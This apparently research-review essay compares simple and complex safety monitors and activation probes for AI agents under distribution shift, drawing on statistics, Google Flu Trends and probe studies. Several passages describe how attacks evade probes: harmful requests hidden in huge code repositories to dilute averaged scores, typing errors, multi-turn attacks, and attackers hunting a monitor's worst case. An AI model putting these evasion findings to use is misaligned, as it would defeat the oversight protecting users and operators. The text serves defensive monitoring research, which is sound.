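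The fixed weight beats the learned weight whenever it lies within √*V* of μ, so it does not have to be accurate. That range is −0.2 to 0.8 with one source, 0.05 to 0.55 with four, and about 0.2 to 0.4 with 25. A designer who knows only that irreversible actions tend to be worse could easily pick a weight within the first range, and would have a fair chance with the second. Likewise, a count of warning signs can work under shift because its equal weights only need to be roughly right.

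The best shrinkage is hard to find in practice. Suppose the developer has data from one source, where the fitted weight is 0.3, and chooses the multiplier by cross-validation on random splits. The fitted weight predicts held-out examples from that source about as well as any weight can, so cross-validation will give a multiplier close to 0.999. The best multiplier for a new source is 0.26. These multipliers correspond to ridge penalties θ of about 11 and about 27,800. The developer will therefore shrink far too little and end up near the 0.50 in the first column.

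Estimating τ requires several sources, and the estimate is imprecise when there are only a few. If the weights are normally distributed, an estimate of τ² from four sources has a standard error of about 80% of τ². Pooling the estimate over ten independent cues with the same τ reduces this to about 26%. The strongest alternative to a simple monitor under this kind of shift is therefore a classifier that uses many cues and has its shrinkage tuned on whole held-out sources. It is less clear how an LLM judge would compare. Its pretraining covered a very wide range of sources, which may make its implicit weights more like those in the bottom rows of the table, but nobody chose those sources to resemble agent transcripts.

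### A known change

The model so far treats changes as unpredictable, but an operator sometimes knows which way a cue has changed. With ample data, the learned weight equals *w*, the true weight in training. If the true weight in deployment is *w*′, keeping the old weight gives a loss of (*w* − *w*′)² and dropping the cue gives a loss of *w*′². For a positive *w*, dropping the cue is better once *w*′ falls below half of *w*, which includes every case where the cue has reversed. If the weight falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the loss is 0.04 from keeping the cue and 0.16 from dropping it. If it falls to 0.2, the loss is 0.16 from keeping the cue and 0.04 from dropping it. After a complete reversal, the loss from keeping the cue is four times the loss from dropping it.

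Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulated a complete reversal in the effects of some cues. The outcome in their data depends on one causal cue, whose weight is fixed, and on several other cues, whose weights are all multiplied by a number *s*. They trained linear regressions on data with *s* = 1. On new data with *s* = 1, the regression with all the cues did better than the one with only the causal cue. On data with *s* = −1, it did worse. If the causal cue is independent of the others, the calculation above puts the switch at *s* = 0.5, so removing the other cues improves predictions only after they have lost more than half their strength.

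Anthropic's decision to allow searches of source code for security holes is a change of this sort. After that, such a request should have had roughly zero weight on its own, so a monitor that ignored the cue would beat one that kept the old weight. But Anthropic knew the new policy, so it could also have relabelled its old examples and refitted the classifier. Dropping a cue is most useful when someone knows that it has become unreliable but has no new labels. A later section covers prompt classifiers that learned shortcuts, where the developer may not know that a cue is unreliable.

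### What the small model leaves out

The model assumes independent cues. If two cues have a correlation of *r* and the developer drops the second before fitting, the first cue's weight increases by *r* times the second's weight. Any instability in the dropped cue then partly remains in the monitor. For example, if a developer removes the user's tone from a classifier, the classifier may pick up some of the same signal from punctuation.

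The model also measures squared error, while a monitor usually has to rank actions or decide which to flag. If a monitor has only one cue, its ranking depends on the sign of the cue's weight, not the size. With the numbers above and weights that follow a bell curve, the cue points in its usual direction in 73% of sources, so a developer who fixes the sign from general knowledge will be right that often. A sign learned from one source is right in 60% of new sources, and one learned from four sources is right in 67%. All three rank actions better than having no cue, although dropping the cue gave a lower squared error than using the weight learned from one source. An unreliable cue harms a ranking most when it has too much weight compared with better cues.

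Finally, the new source's weight has to come from the same distribution as the old sources' weights. An attacker who studies the monitor will instead look for the source on which the monitor does worst. Much of the theory on distribution shift is about this worst case.

### Guarantees against the worst case

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assume that some subset of the cues is invariant, meaning that the outcome has the same distribution given those cues in every source, while the other cues may relate to the outcome in any way. They prove that a predictor using only the invariant subset has the smallest worst-case error over all new sources that satisfy this assumption. Putting any weight on another cue makes the worst-case error unbounded, because in some possible source that cue's relation to the outcome is strongly reversed.

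They also prove a result about the average case. In their example, the unstable cue is an effect of the outcome, and the strength of the effect varies between sources. In monitoring, an apology might be such a cue, since an agent may apologise after doing harm, but some models apologise far more readily than others. If the strength averages zero across sources, a regression on the pooled data is never better on average than one that ignores the cue. If the average is not zero, ignoring the cue wins once the strength varies enough between sources. This is close to the small model, where dropping the cue always wins at μ = 0 and otherwise wins only if τ is large enough for the number of sources.

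To find an invariant subset, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues fit a regression to every subset of cues and check whether its errors have the same distribution in all the training sources. Among the subsets that pass, they choose the one that predicts best. The check requires at least two sources. Even with many, it can't show that the subset will stay invariant in a new source, and they state that this assumption can't be tested on the training data.

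The usual reason to believe in invariance is causal. If a cue helps cause the outcome, its effect should stay the same when something else changes how often the cue occurs. Deleting the only copy of a file does the same damage whether agents do it daily or once a year. But this argument requires that nothing changes the outcome directly, and a company changes it directly when it redefines "unsafe". In the source-code example, the label changed even though the causes of a request stayed the same.

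Guarding against unlimited shifts leads to larger errors than necessary if the actual shifts are limited. In the small model, suppose the cue's correct weight after the shift could be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.3. A weight of zero would be best only if the cue could count as strongly against harm as for it.

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, introduced, lets a developer choose how large a shift to guard against. It needs a variable that records where each example came from, such as the source, which they call the anchor. Let *e* be the prediction error on an example and *ē* the average error in that example's source. The method chooses the weights that minimise

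E[(*e* − *ē*)²] + γ E[*ē*²].

The first term is the variation of errors within sources and the second is the variation between them. At γ = 1, minimising their sum is ordinary regression. A higher γ penalises weights that make the monitor systematically too harsh or too lenient in some sources. For linear systems, the sum provably equals the worst-case error under shifts up to a certain size. The shifts must be of the same kind as those between the training sources, and γ sets how much larger they may be.

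One of their examples has a hidden variable. To put it in terms of monitoring, let *X* be how many files an agent deletes, *Y* the harm, and *H* how badly the agent misread its task, which the monitor doesn't observe. Sources differ by *A*, which is −1 or 1, and

*X* = *A* + *H* + noise,
*Y* = *X* + 2*H* + noise,

where *H* and both noise terms have variance one. The true effect of *X* on *Y* is 1. Ordinary regression gives *X* a weight of 1.67, because many deletions are also a sign of a misread task. Now suppose that agents in a new source do larger clean-up jobs, which adds a fixed amount to *X* without any more misreading. The table shows the mean squared error that follows from these equations.

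| Addition to *X* | Ordinary regression (weight 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (weight 1.29) | Causal weight (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The causal weight has the same error however large the shift. But it beats ordinary regression only when the addition exceeds 2, twice the size of the shifts in training, and beats anchor regression only beyond about 3.5. Ordinary regression is best for small shifts because the sign of a misread task is informative, and the causal weight ignores it.

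The protection also depends on where the shift occurs. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden variable instead, and the causal weight does worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every size of shift. In the monitoring version, this would be a new agent that misreads its tasks more often, so the monitor would need a cue that reflects the misreading.

### When shift calls for less shrinkage

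These results might suggest that a developer who expects shift should always shrink the weights more. *Causal Regularization* (2019) tentatively recommends stronger regularisation than predictive tests suggest when the aim is a causal model. If the deployed monitor measures the same cues with additional independent noise, its expected squared error rises by exactly the variance of the new noise times the squared weight, summed over the cues. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that this has the form of a ridge penalty, so ridge regression is the best protection against cues that become noisier.

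Other shifts have the opposite effect. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out the best ridge penalty for very large samples with many cues. They found that under shift it can be negative, which makes the weights larger than ordinary regression would. In one of their examples, there are half as many cues as training examples, and every true weight is twice as large in deployment as in training. The best penalty in this case is negative, but it would be positive without the shift.

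The small model gives the same result when the average weight changes. If the weights in new sources average ν instead of μ, the best multiplier for the learned weight becomes

μν / (μ² + *V*).

With four sources and the earlier numbers, this exceeds one when ν is above about 0.51, and the developer should then increase the learned weight. This could happen to a monitor for agents. Network access may be a mild warning sign for an agent that can do little with it, but a much stronger one for a later agent that can break into other machines. A monitor with heavily shrunk weights from the earlier period would underweight the cue even more than an ordinary classifier would.

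Patil and colleagues prove that changing how often cues occur never changes the best penalty if the true weights are random, with no preferred direction. If the weights do have a preferred direction and there are more cues than examples, the best penalty can again be negative. This is because regression with more cues than examples shrinks the weights even at a penalty of zero, and a negative penalty removes some of that shrinkage. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, removing the digits 2, 3 and 4 from the test images lowered the best penalty from 1.03 to −0.48.

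They studied the best possible penalty but did not offer a way to find it from training data when the weights have a preferred direction. An operator can't tell from old data whether a cue will get stronger or weaker. When the direction of change is unknown, shrinkage is the better choice in the small model. An operator should do the opposite only with a specific reason to expect stronger cues.

### Causal features in sixteen datasets

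*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether dropping unstable cues helps on real data. It used 16 classification tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as groups of people or places, so that models could be trained on some and tested on others. For each task, Nastl and Hardt drew on existing research to pick the features that almost certainly cause the outcome, and a larger set that arguably do. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 were arguably causal. Six were effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

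In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were more accurate in new domains than models with only causal features. They also lost no more accuracy when moved from the old domains to the new ones. Adding features caused by the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. The models included tree ensembles, several neural networks and methods designed for domain shift, each tuned on data from the training domains. Causal learning methods did no better than standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal features.

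This is strong evidence against removing cues merely because they aren't causes. In the terms of the small model, the extra cues' weights must have varied little compared with their average size, so even a few sources were enough to learn them. But some of the causal sets were extremely small. The one for predicting deaths in hospital had 5 features out of 7,491. Removing fewer features might have done less harm, and the arguably causal sets did do better than the strictly causal ones.

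Machlanski and colleagues dispute the interpretation. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many of the features labelled causal were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. Examples were place of birth and race in the income task, and age in a task on public health insurance. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. In their view, either some labels were wrong or unmeasured causes interfered, so the test did not meet the conditions of the theory. Nastl and Hardt largely agree on that last point, saying that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs.

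On either reading, the developer has to measure how a cue's weight varies between sources. A plausible explanation of why a cue causes harm doesn't guarantee that its weight is stable, and a mere symptom may be stable enough to keep. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) shows that when misleading cues reverse in new domains, models with higher accuracy on familiar data no longer reliably have higher accuracy on new data. The developer can therefore also check whether the classifiers that do better on familiar data do better on held-out sources. If they do, that is some evidence that no important cue has reversed.

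None of the 16 tasks involved anyone trying to fool the model. A person can't easily change their age or education to alter a prediction about diabetes, but an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds. The results are therefore more informative about ordinary changes in users and projects than about attacks.

### Last week's flu figure

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a large model that failed when conditions changed. It used Google searches to estimate the current share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. Its estimates for the following season had an average correlation of 0.97 with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It then missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google expanded it to about 160 variables, and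 the new version overestimated the share in 100 of 108 weeks between 2011 and 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts that in February 2013 *Nature* reported estimates more than double the official share. Google shut the system down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that has no parameters and predicts that this week's share of doctor visits related to flu will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. They suggest several reasons. The model had learned that flu comes in winter, so it missed a summer outbreak. Its first two versions also became less accurate the longer they were in use. News reports may also have led healthy people to search for flu.

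The comparison is weaker evidence for simplicity than it first appears, because the two methods had different information for most of the period. The rule always used last week's official figure, while Google Flu Trends relied on searches alone until its last update in 2014. A regression with two parameters, updated every week from the same official figure, was as accurate as the rule. The main comparison also used figures that the CDC had later revised. With the figures as first published, the regression had the lowest average error (0.24), followed by the rule (0.27) and Google Flu Trends (0.42). The last version of Google Flu Trends used both searches and official figures, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues do not report its average error separately.

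Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, doubts that simplicity explains the result and asks whether adaptability might instead. One of the original tests supports adaptability, because an equally simple rule that used the figure from the same week a year earlier had an average error of 0.73, almost twice that of Google Flu Trends. The successful rule worked because its one data point was recent.

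In a variant of the small model, a cue's weight changes each month by a random step with variance δ², and the developer has *n* examples per month. Averaging over more months reduces the noise but brings in outdated weights, so an additional source helps only if it is recent enough. Using only the latest month is more accurate than using any longer, equally weighted window when δ² is more than 2σ²/*n*. With 1,000 examples a month and σ = 1, this happens once the typical step, δ, exceeds about 0.045. If δ is 0.1, a weight learned from the latest month predicts the next month's true weight with a mean squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.045 for a weight learned from a full year.

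Operators of monitors rarely have data as good as the flu figures. The CDC publishes an official figure every week, so forecasters soon find out about every error. An operator learns about false positives when users complain or reviewers check the flags, but may never learn about an unsafe action that the monitor missed. Refitting the monitor on last month's reviewed flags would therefore do little to correct its misses.

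Hand (2006) argues in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that simple classifiers usually perform almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that the remaining difference may be smaller than uncertainties that standard comparisons leave out. One such uncertainty is population drift, a change over time in the cases a classifier receives. In the small model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples within one source lowers the excess error by 0.0009, while moving to a new source raises it by 0.5. A benchmark that draws its test cases from the training source would measure only the first change.

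Hand's claim is more modest than a less-is-more effect, because a simple method that is almost as good still performs slightly worse when the distribution doesn't change. In a *Comment* on the paper, Stine criticized its evidence, having expected many more examples of complex models failing, given Hand's long work on real credit data. Stine also noted that statisticians have good methods for tracking drift. Hand agreed in a *Rejoinder*, but asked how often anyone builds them into a classifier. Beating a classifier that was trained once and never updated is therefore weak evidence for a simple monitor. A fairer comparison is with a classifier that its developer refits as new labels arrive.

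## Simple and complex probes on a model's activations

Probes are a good test case for these arguments because a developer can train simple and complex ones on the same examples. They also have unusually many cues, since each activation is one. At each layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, every token (a word or part of a word) has 5,376 activations. Even 50,000 labelled prompts would give fewer than ten cases per cue, the range in which tallying has tended to do well. The activations also form about 14 million pairs, and a probe can use or ignore the correlation within each pair.

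### From activations to a decision

The developer first picks a layer of the monitored model, often near the middle, and records the activations *x*ⱼ of each token *j*. The probe turns these into a score for the token. In a linear probe, the score is the weighted sum *w*·*x*ⱼ. The probe then aggregates the *n* token scores into one score for the whole text, most simply by averaging them:

*f* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ.

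It flags the text if *f* exceeds a threshold. A probe can ignore information both when it scores tokens and when it aggregates the scores.

| Step | Variant | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Difference of means | Correlations and interactions between activations |
| Scoring | Logistic regression | Interactions |
| Scoring | Polynomial | Interactions above a chosen degree |
| Scoring | Small neural network | Nothing in principle |
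| Aggregation | Last token only | The activations of all earlier tokens |
| Aggregation | Average | Where in the text a high score occurs |
| Aggregation | Maximum | Everything but the highest-scoring token or passage |
| Aggregation | Attention (learned weights for tokens) | Nothing in principle |

An interaction means that the effect of one activation depends on the value of another. The model's activations at the last token already carry information about the text before it, so a probe that ignores earlier tokens does not lose all the information in them.

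### How two linear probes come to disagree

The weights of a difference-of-means probe are the average activations of the unsafe examples minus those of the safe ones, *w* = μᵤ − μₛ. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that, with unlimited data and if the activations vary in the same way in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μᵤ − μₛ). The covariance matrix Σ records how the activations vary together.

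In an invented example with two activations, the first averages 1 in unsafe prompts and −1 in safe ones, and the second averages 0 in both. Safe and unsafe prompts are equally common. Both activations shift by the same random amount, with variance 1, depending on how technical the prompt is, and each also has its own noise with variance 0.25. The difference-of-means probe gives the activations weights of 1 and 0. Logistic regression gives them weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8, because subtracting 0.8 times the second activation from the first removes most of the shift caused by technical content.

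| Source of new prompts | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 81% correct | 93% correct |
| Technical content now moves the two activations in opposite directions | 81% | 70% |
| Prompts are more technical, which adds 1 to both activations on average | 73% | 92% |

Ignoring the correlation protects the difference-of-means probe if the correlation reverses. But if technical prompts only become more common, the probe flags half of the safe ones, while logistic regression flags 12%. If the covariance changes but the variances don't, logistic regression remains better until the covariance has shrunk by half, which is also the cut-off for dropping a cue whose weight has changed.

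The two methods are also ends of one scale, as tallying and regression were for Parpart and colleagues. If a developer trains logistic regression on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and keeps strengthening a ridge penalty, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach those of the difference of means. A moderate penalty would give the second activation a weight between −0.8 and 0, relative to the first. A difference-of-means probe is therefore best compared with a logistic probe that has a well-chosen penalty.

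### Tests of difference of means against logistic regression

Marks and Tegmark trained difference-of-means and logistic regression probes to tell true statements from false ones in three sizes of LLaMA 2, a family of open models. They trained the probes on simple statements, such as which city is in which country, and tested them on other datasets, including one of Spanish translations. The difference-of-means probe did worse than logistic regression on the smallest model and about as well on the two larger ones. Shifting a model's activations along the difference-of-means directions changed its judgments of true and false more than the other methods did in seven of eight conditions. That is useful for steering a model, but monitoring only requires predicting the label.

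In the more recent *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine detected true statements most accurately. Difference of means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse. However, the test statements were a random fifth of the same data, so this comparison involved no distribution shift.

Mahato and Ren (2026) tested probes under a visual shift in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. OpenVLA turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which lowered the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%, and trained probes to recognise when the robot was about to fail. They then applied the probes, without refitting, to episodes with a displaced camera image. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores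 higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Test episodes | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with part of the image covered | 0.654 | 0.972 |
| Failures with a displaced image | 0.635 | 0.689 |
| All episodes with a displaced image | 0.731 | 0.725 |

Logistic regression lost most of its lead under the shift, and the simpler difference-of-means probe was slightly ahead when successful episodes were also counted. However, Mahato and Ren computed the difference of means from averages over whole episodes but trained the logistic probe on the individual steps before a failure. Those more precise labels may explain its early lead. The test episodes also used the same tasks and starting positions as the training episodes, so even the displaced images were a fairly mild shift.

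Both methods can fail when the shift is larger. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) attributes the poor transfer of logistic truthfulness probes between tasks to their nearly perpendicular directions, so the best direction for one task is almost no help in finding the best direction for another. In the previous section's small model, this means the weights vary so much between sources that a developer needs more sources, whichever linear method they use.

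### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how well probes work under distribution shift, as part of the research behind Google's deployed probes. They trained on 3,175 prompts, only 41 of which were multi-turn attacks, conversations that become harmful over several messages. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, then chose the best run and its threshold using validation data that contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts.

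They then tested the probes on nine kinds of data, including long prompts, known jailbreaks and model-written attacks, none of which were in the training data. Ordinary prompts were in both the training and test data, but came from different Google products. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens because the researchers had padded coding requests with whole code repositories. They made the long attacks by putting a harmful request before, after or among such repositories.

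The table shows results for five of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn chats flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Model-written attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% | 70% | 48% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 2% | 14% | 5% | 75% | 3% | 14% |
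| Attention | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3% | 2% | 43% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 3% | 1% | 26% | 11% | 2% | 42% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 1% | 29% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% | 9% | 21% |

The developers fitted the weights of both linear probes in the same way. One probe averages the token scores over the whole text, while the other takes the highest value reached by a moving average in which each token's influence halves with every token after it. Changing only how the scores are combined reduced the share of missed long attacks from 99% to 2%, so the weights were already good enough to recognise the attacks.

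Averaging can badly dilute the signal in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt's score. Training on more short prompts would not have fixed this, because the probe would still have averaged over the whole text. The error came from bias rather than variance. Attention can fail in the same way because it gives every token some positive weight. In this example, each harmful token would need about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary one for the harmful tokens to make up half of the total weight.

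Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt has more chances to trigger a false flag. If each harmless passage of ten tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring too high, and passages are independent, the chance of a false flag is 0.02% for a prompt of 200 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000. The linear probe with the moving average flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts, a rate that would make it useless in deployment. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of the long harmless prompts.

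This repair combines simple and complex elements. The selected probe scores tokens with a small neural network, which is more complex than a linear probe. But for each of its ten sets of attention weights, its final step keeps only the highest-scoring window, so it discards far more than an average does. Averaging failed on long prompts because it ignored where the signal was.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. Neither remedy helped as much with the other shifts. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of the model-written ones. On multi-turn data, changing the linear probe's aggregation mostly replaced missed attacks with false flags, and informedness fell from 0.28 to 0.19. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a suitable architecture. The comparison in the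 table supports this for long prompts, but it doesn't show how much adding more multi-turn data would have helped.

Their linear probe could probably have been stronger. On a set of public classification tasks, linear probes trained with the same setup had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression had reached about 0.95 in earlier research. They suspect they had tuned the setup for larger probes. This weakens any general conclusion about linear scoring, but it can't explain the 99% miss rate, which disappeared with a different aggregation rule.

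The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the lowest overall error at 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe and 6.2% for the averaging linear probe. This measure counts a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The estimates have wide uncertainty, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, so a current judge may do better.

### When averaging is the right choice

Averaging works when the evidence is spread through the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They used synthetic prompts for training and six outside datasets for testing. Attention did best overall, with averaging only slightly behind. Probes that used the maximum did less well on most datasets, and those that used only the last token did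 consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

Aggregation rules also differ in how well they handle typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a linear probe on the last token of the message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the errors and 85.4% with them. A small neural network on the same token lost just as much, so linear scoring didn't cause the drop. Probes that used the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

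The result changed when the researchers put a typing error in every second word. The simple probe, a linear one on the last token, lost 7 points. A more complex probe, a small neural network averaged over the whole message, lost 17, but an attention probe and a maximum-based probe lost about 4 each.

### What polynomial probes add

A polynomial probe starts from a linear one and adds products of activations. In the version by Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, the score is

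*b* + *w*·*z* + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(*u*ₖᵣ·*z*)^*k*,

where *z* is the average of the activations over all tokens, *k* runs from 2 to 5 and *r* from 1 to 64. The squared terms contain products of two activations, the cubed terms products of three, and so on. Training starts with the linear part, freezes it and then adds one degree at a time. For Gemma 3 27B, this raises the number of weights from 5,377 to about 1.4 million.

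Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with about 87,000 training examples. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. On the WildGuardMix test set, the polynomial probe beat the linear one on all four models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points.

They then tested the Gemma probes on three other datasets. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, the linear probe caught 99% of them and the polynomial probe caught 100%. The other two datasets also contain harmless text.

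| Dataset and probe | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, linear | 78.7% | 12.5% | 0.66 |
| ToxicChat, polynomial | 82.2% | 8.0% | 0.74 |
| OpenAI moderation, linear | 85.4% | 32.6% | 0.53 |
| OpenAI moderation, polynomial | 90.0% | 32.0% | 0.58 |

The polynomial probe therefore kept its advantage on unseen data, and its gain in informedness there was larger than the small F1 gains might suggest. This is evidence against the simple probe, though it comes from one model, one layer and one threshold. Many of the errors also reflect different standards for what counts as harmful, and a probe could not detect that change in standard however complex it was. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers harmless, but the polynomial probe flagged it.

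The large training set also matters. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small samples, for which they expect polynomial probes to need stronger regularisation. With a few hundred examples, the linear probe might well perform better.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

A developer can also keep the probe simple and change what the monitored model computes. After the user's message, the system adds a short instruction to a temporary copy of the model's working memory. It applies the probe at the end of that instruction and then discards the copy, so the model's reply doesn't change. Even a generic instruction helped in experiments by David and colleagues. The loss caused by the clustered typing errors fell from 12 points to 0.6, and the linear probe's accuracy on datasets not used in training rose from 77.5% to 81.5%.

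Tillman and Mossing reported in 2025 that adding an instruction that describes the monitoring task improves detection on new data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used a series of additions to test whether this happens because the instruction supplies information about what to look for. The study used 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and always tested a linear probe on a dataset it had not been trained on. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with adding nothing.

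| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as the real ones, so most of the gain can't come from telling the model what to look for. Asking it to classify seems to matter more. Naming the real classes increased detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, but David and Fomin describe that measurement as noisy.

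For Gemma, they found that the direction separating malicious from benign prompts differed between datasets and became more consistent after the instruction. In the small model, this would be a decrease in τ, the variation of a cue's weight between sources. When they trained a probe on all but one source and tested it on the remaining one, the instruction raised its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen had already reached 0.93 and 0.96 without an added instruction. The gain was generally largest on datasets where the probe had done badly.

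Prompted probing therefore uses more computation without adding weights that must be fitted to labelled cases. It lets a linear probe use the model's processing of the prompt while avoiding the extra variance of a complex probe. The additions also helped attention probes and small neural networks, so their benefit isn't a reason to prefer simple probes over complex ones. The best wording varied with the model and the type of probe.

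### Which probes do best on unseen datasets

David and colleagues also compared five probes on Llama 3.1 8B by leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. The ranking of the probes depends on which measure is used.

| Probe | AUROC within each dataset, averaged | AUROC with datasets pooled | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.81 | 0.80 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.86 | 0.85 | 80.0% |
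| Small neural network, average | 0.84 | 0.75 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.92 | 0.81 | 81.0% |
| Maximum-based | 0.88 | 0.84 | 82.1% |

The attention probe was best at ranking prompts within a dataset. The linear probe with averaging was best at ranking prompts from different datasets together, which is closer to what an operator needs when applying one threshold to mixed traffic. David and colleagues explain that the more complex probes' scores were less comparable between datasets. However, the linear probe led the maximum-based probe by less than one percentage point and did slightly worse at the fixed threshold. The choice of held-out dataset affected the results far more than the choice of probe.

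The simplest probe, a linear one on a single token, was not the best on any of these measures. Averaging with linear scoring has better support, especially when labels are scarce. McKenzie and colleagues found that the averaging probe did best with small training sets, and that the attention probe needed more examples before it outperformed it. This result, which appeared on outside datasets, is consistent with the argument from variance.

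The case for ignoring correlations is weaker. Difference of means tied with logistic regression on the larger LLaMA 2 models and in one version of the robot test, but did not clearly beat it in either case. The later studies also did not tune logistic regression for distribution shift. Oldfield and colleagues chose its penalty on a random part of the training data, and David and Fomin used a fixed one. Tuning the penalty on whole held-out datasets would better test whether a probe should use correlations fully, partly or not at all.

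## Removing features that do not transfer

A ridge penalty shrinks every weight, including those of features that would work well on new data. A developer could instead find and remove only shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training sources but not in new ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this on probes that distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones.

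The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. The malicious prompts include open requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in something an agent will read, such as an email or a tool's output. The harmless prompts include everyday questions and business emails from Enron. Fomin trained linear probes on the last token of the user's message in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and two small versions of Qwen 3.5.

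Ordinary cross-validation trains on a random four fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin compared the two methods by AUROC. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets, so the probe wrongly ranked 0.4% of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across the four models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on held-out datasets.

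Leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy much more for some datasets than for others. On one that mixes jailbreaks with harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On another mixed dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results also varied by model. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

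### How a dataset's identity predicts the label

Fomin merged two similar datasets for the held-out tests, leaving 17 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these 11 datasets, anything that identifies the source also predicts the label. All the Enron emails are harmless, for example, so a probe can do well on them by learning that business emails are safe.

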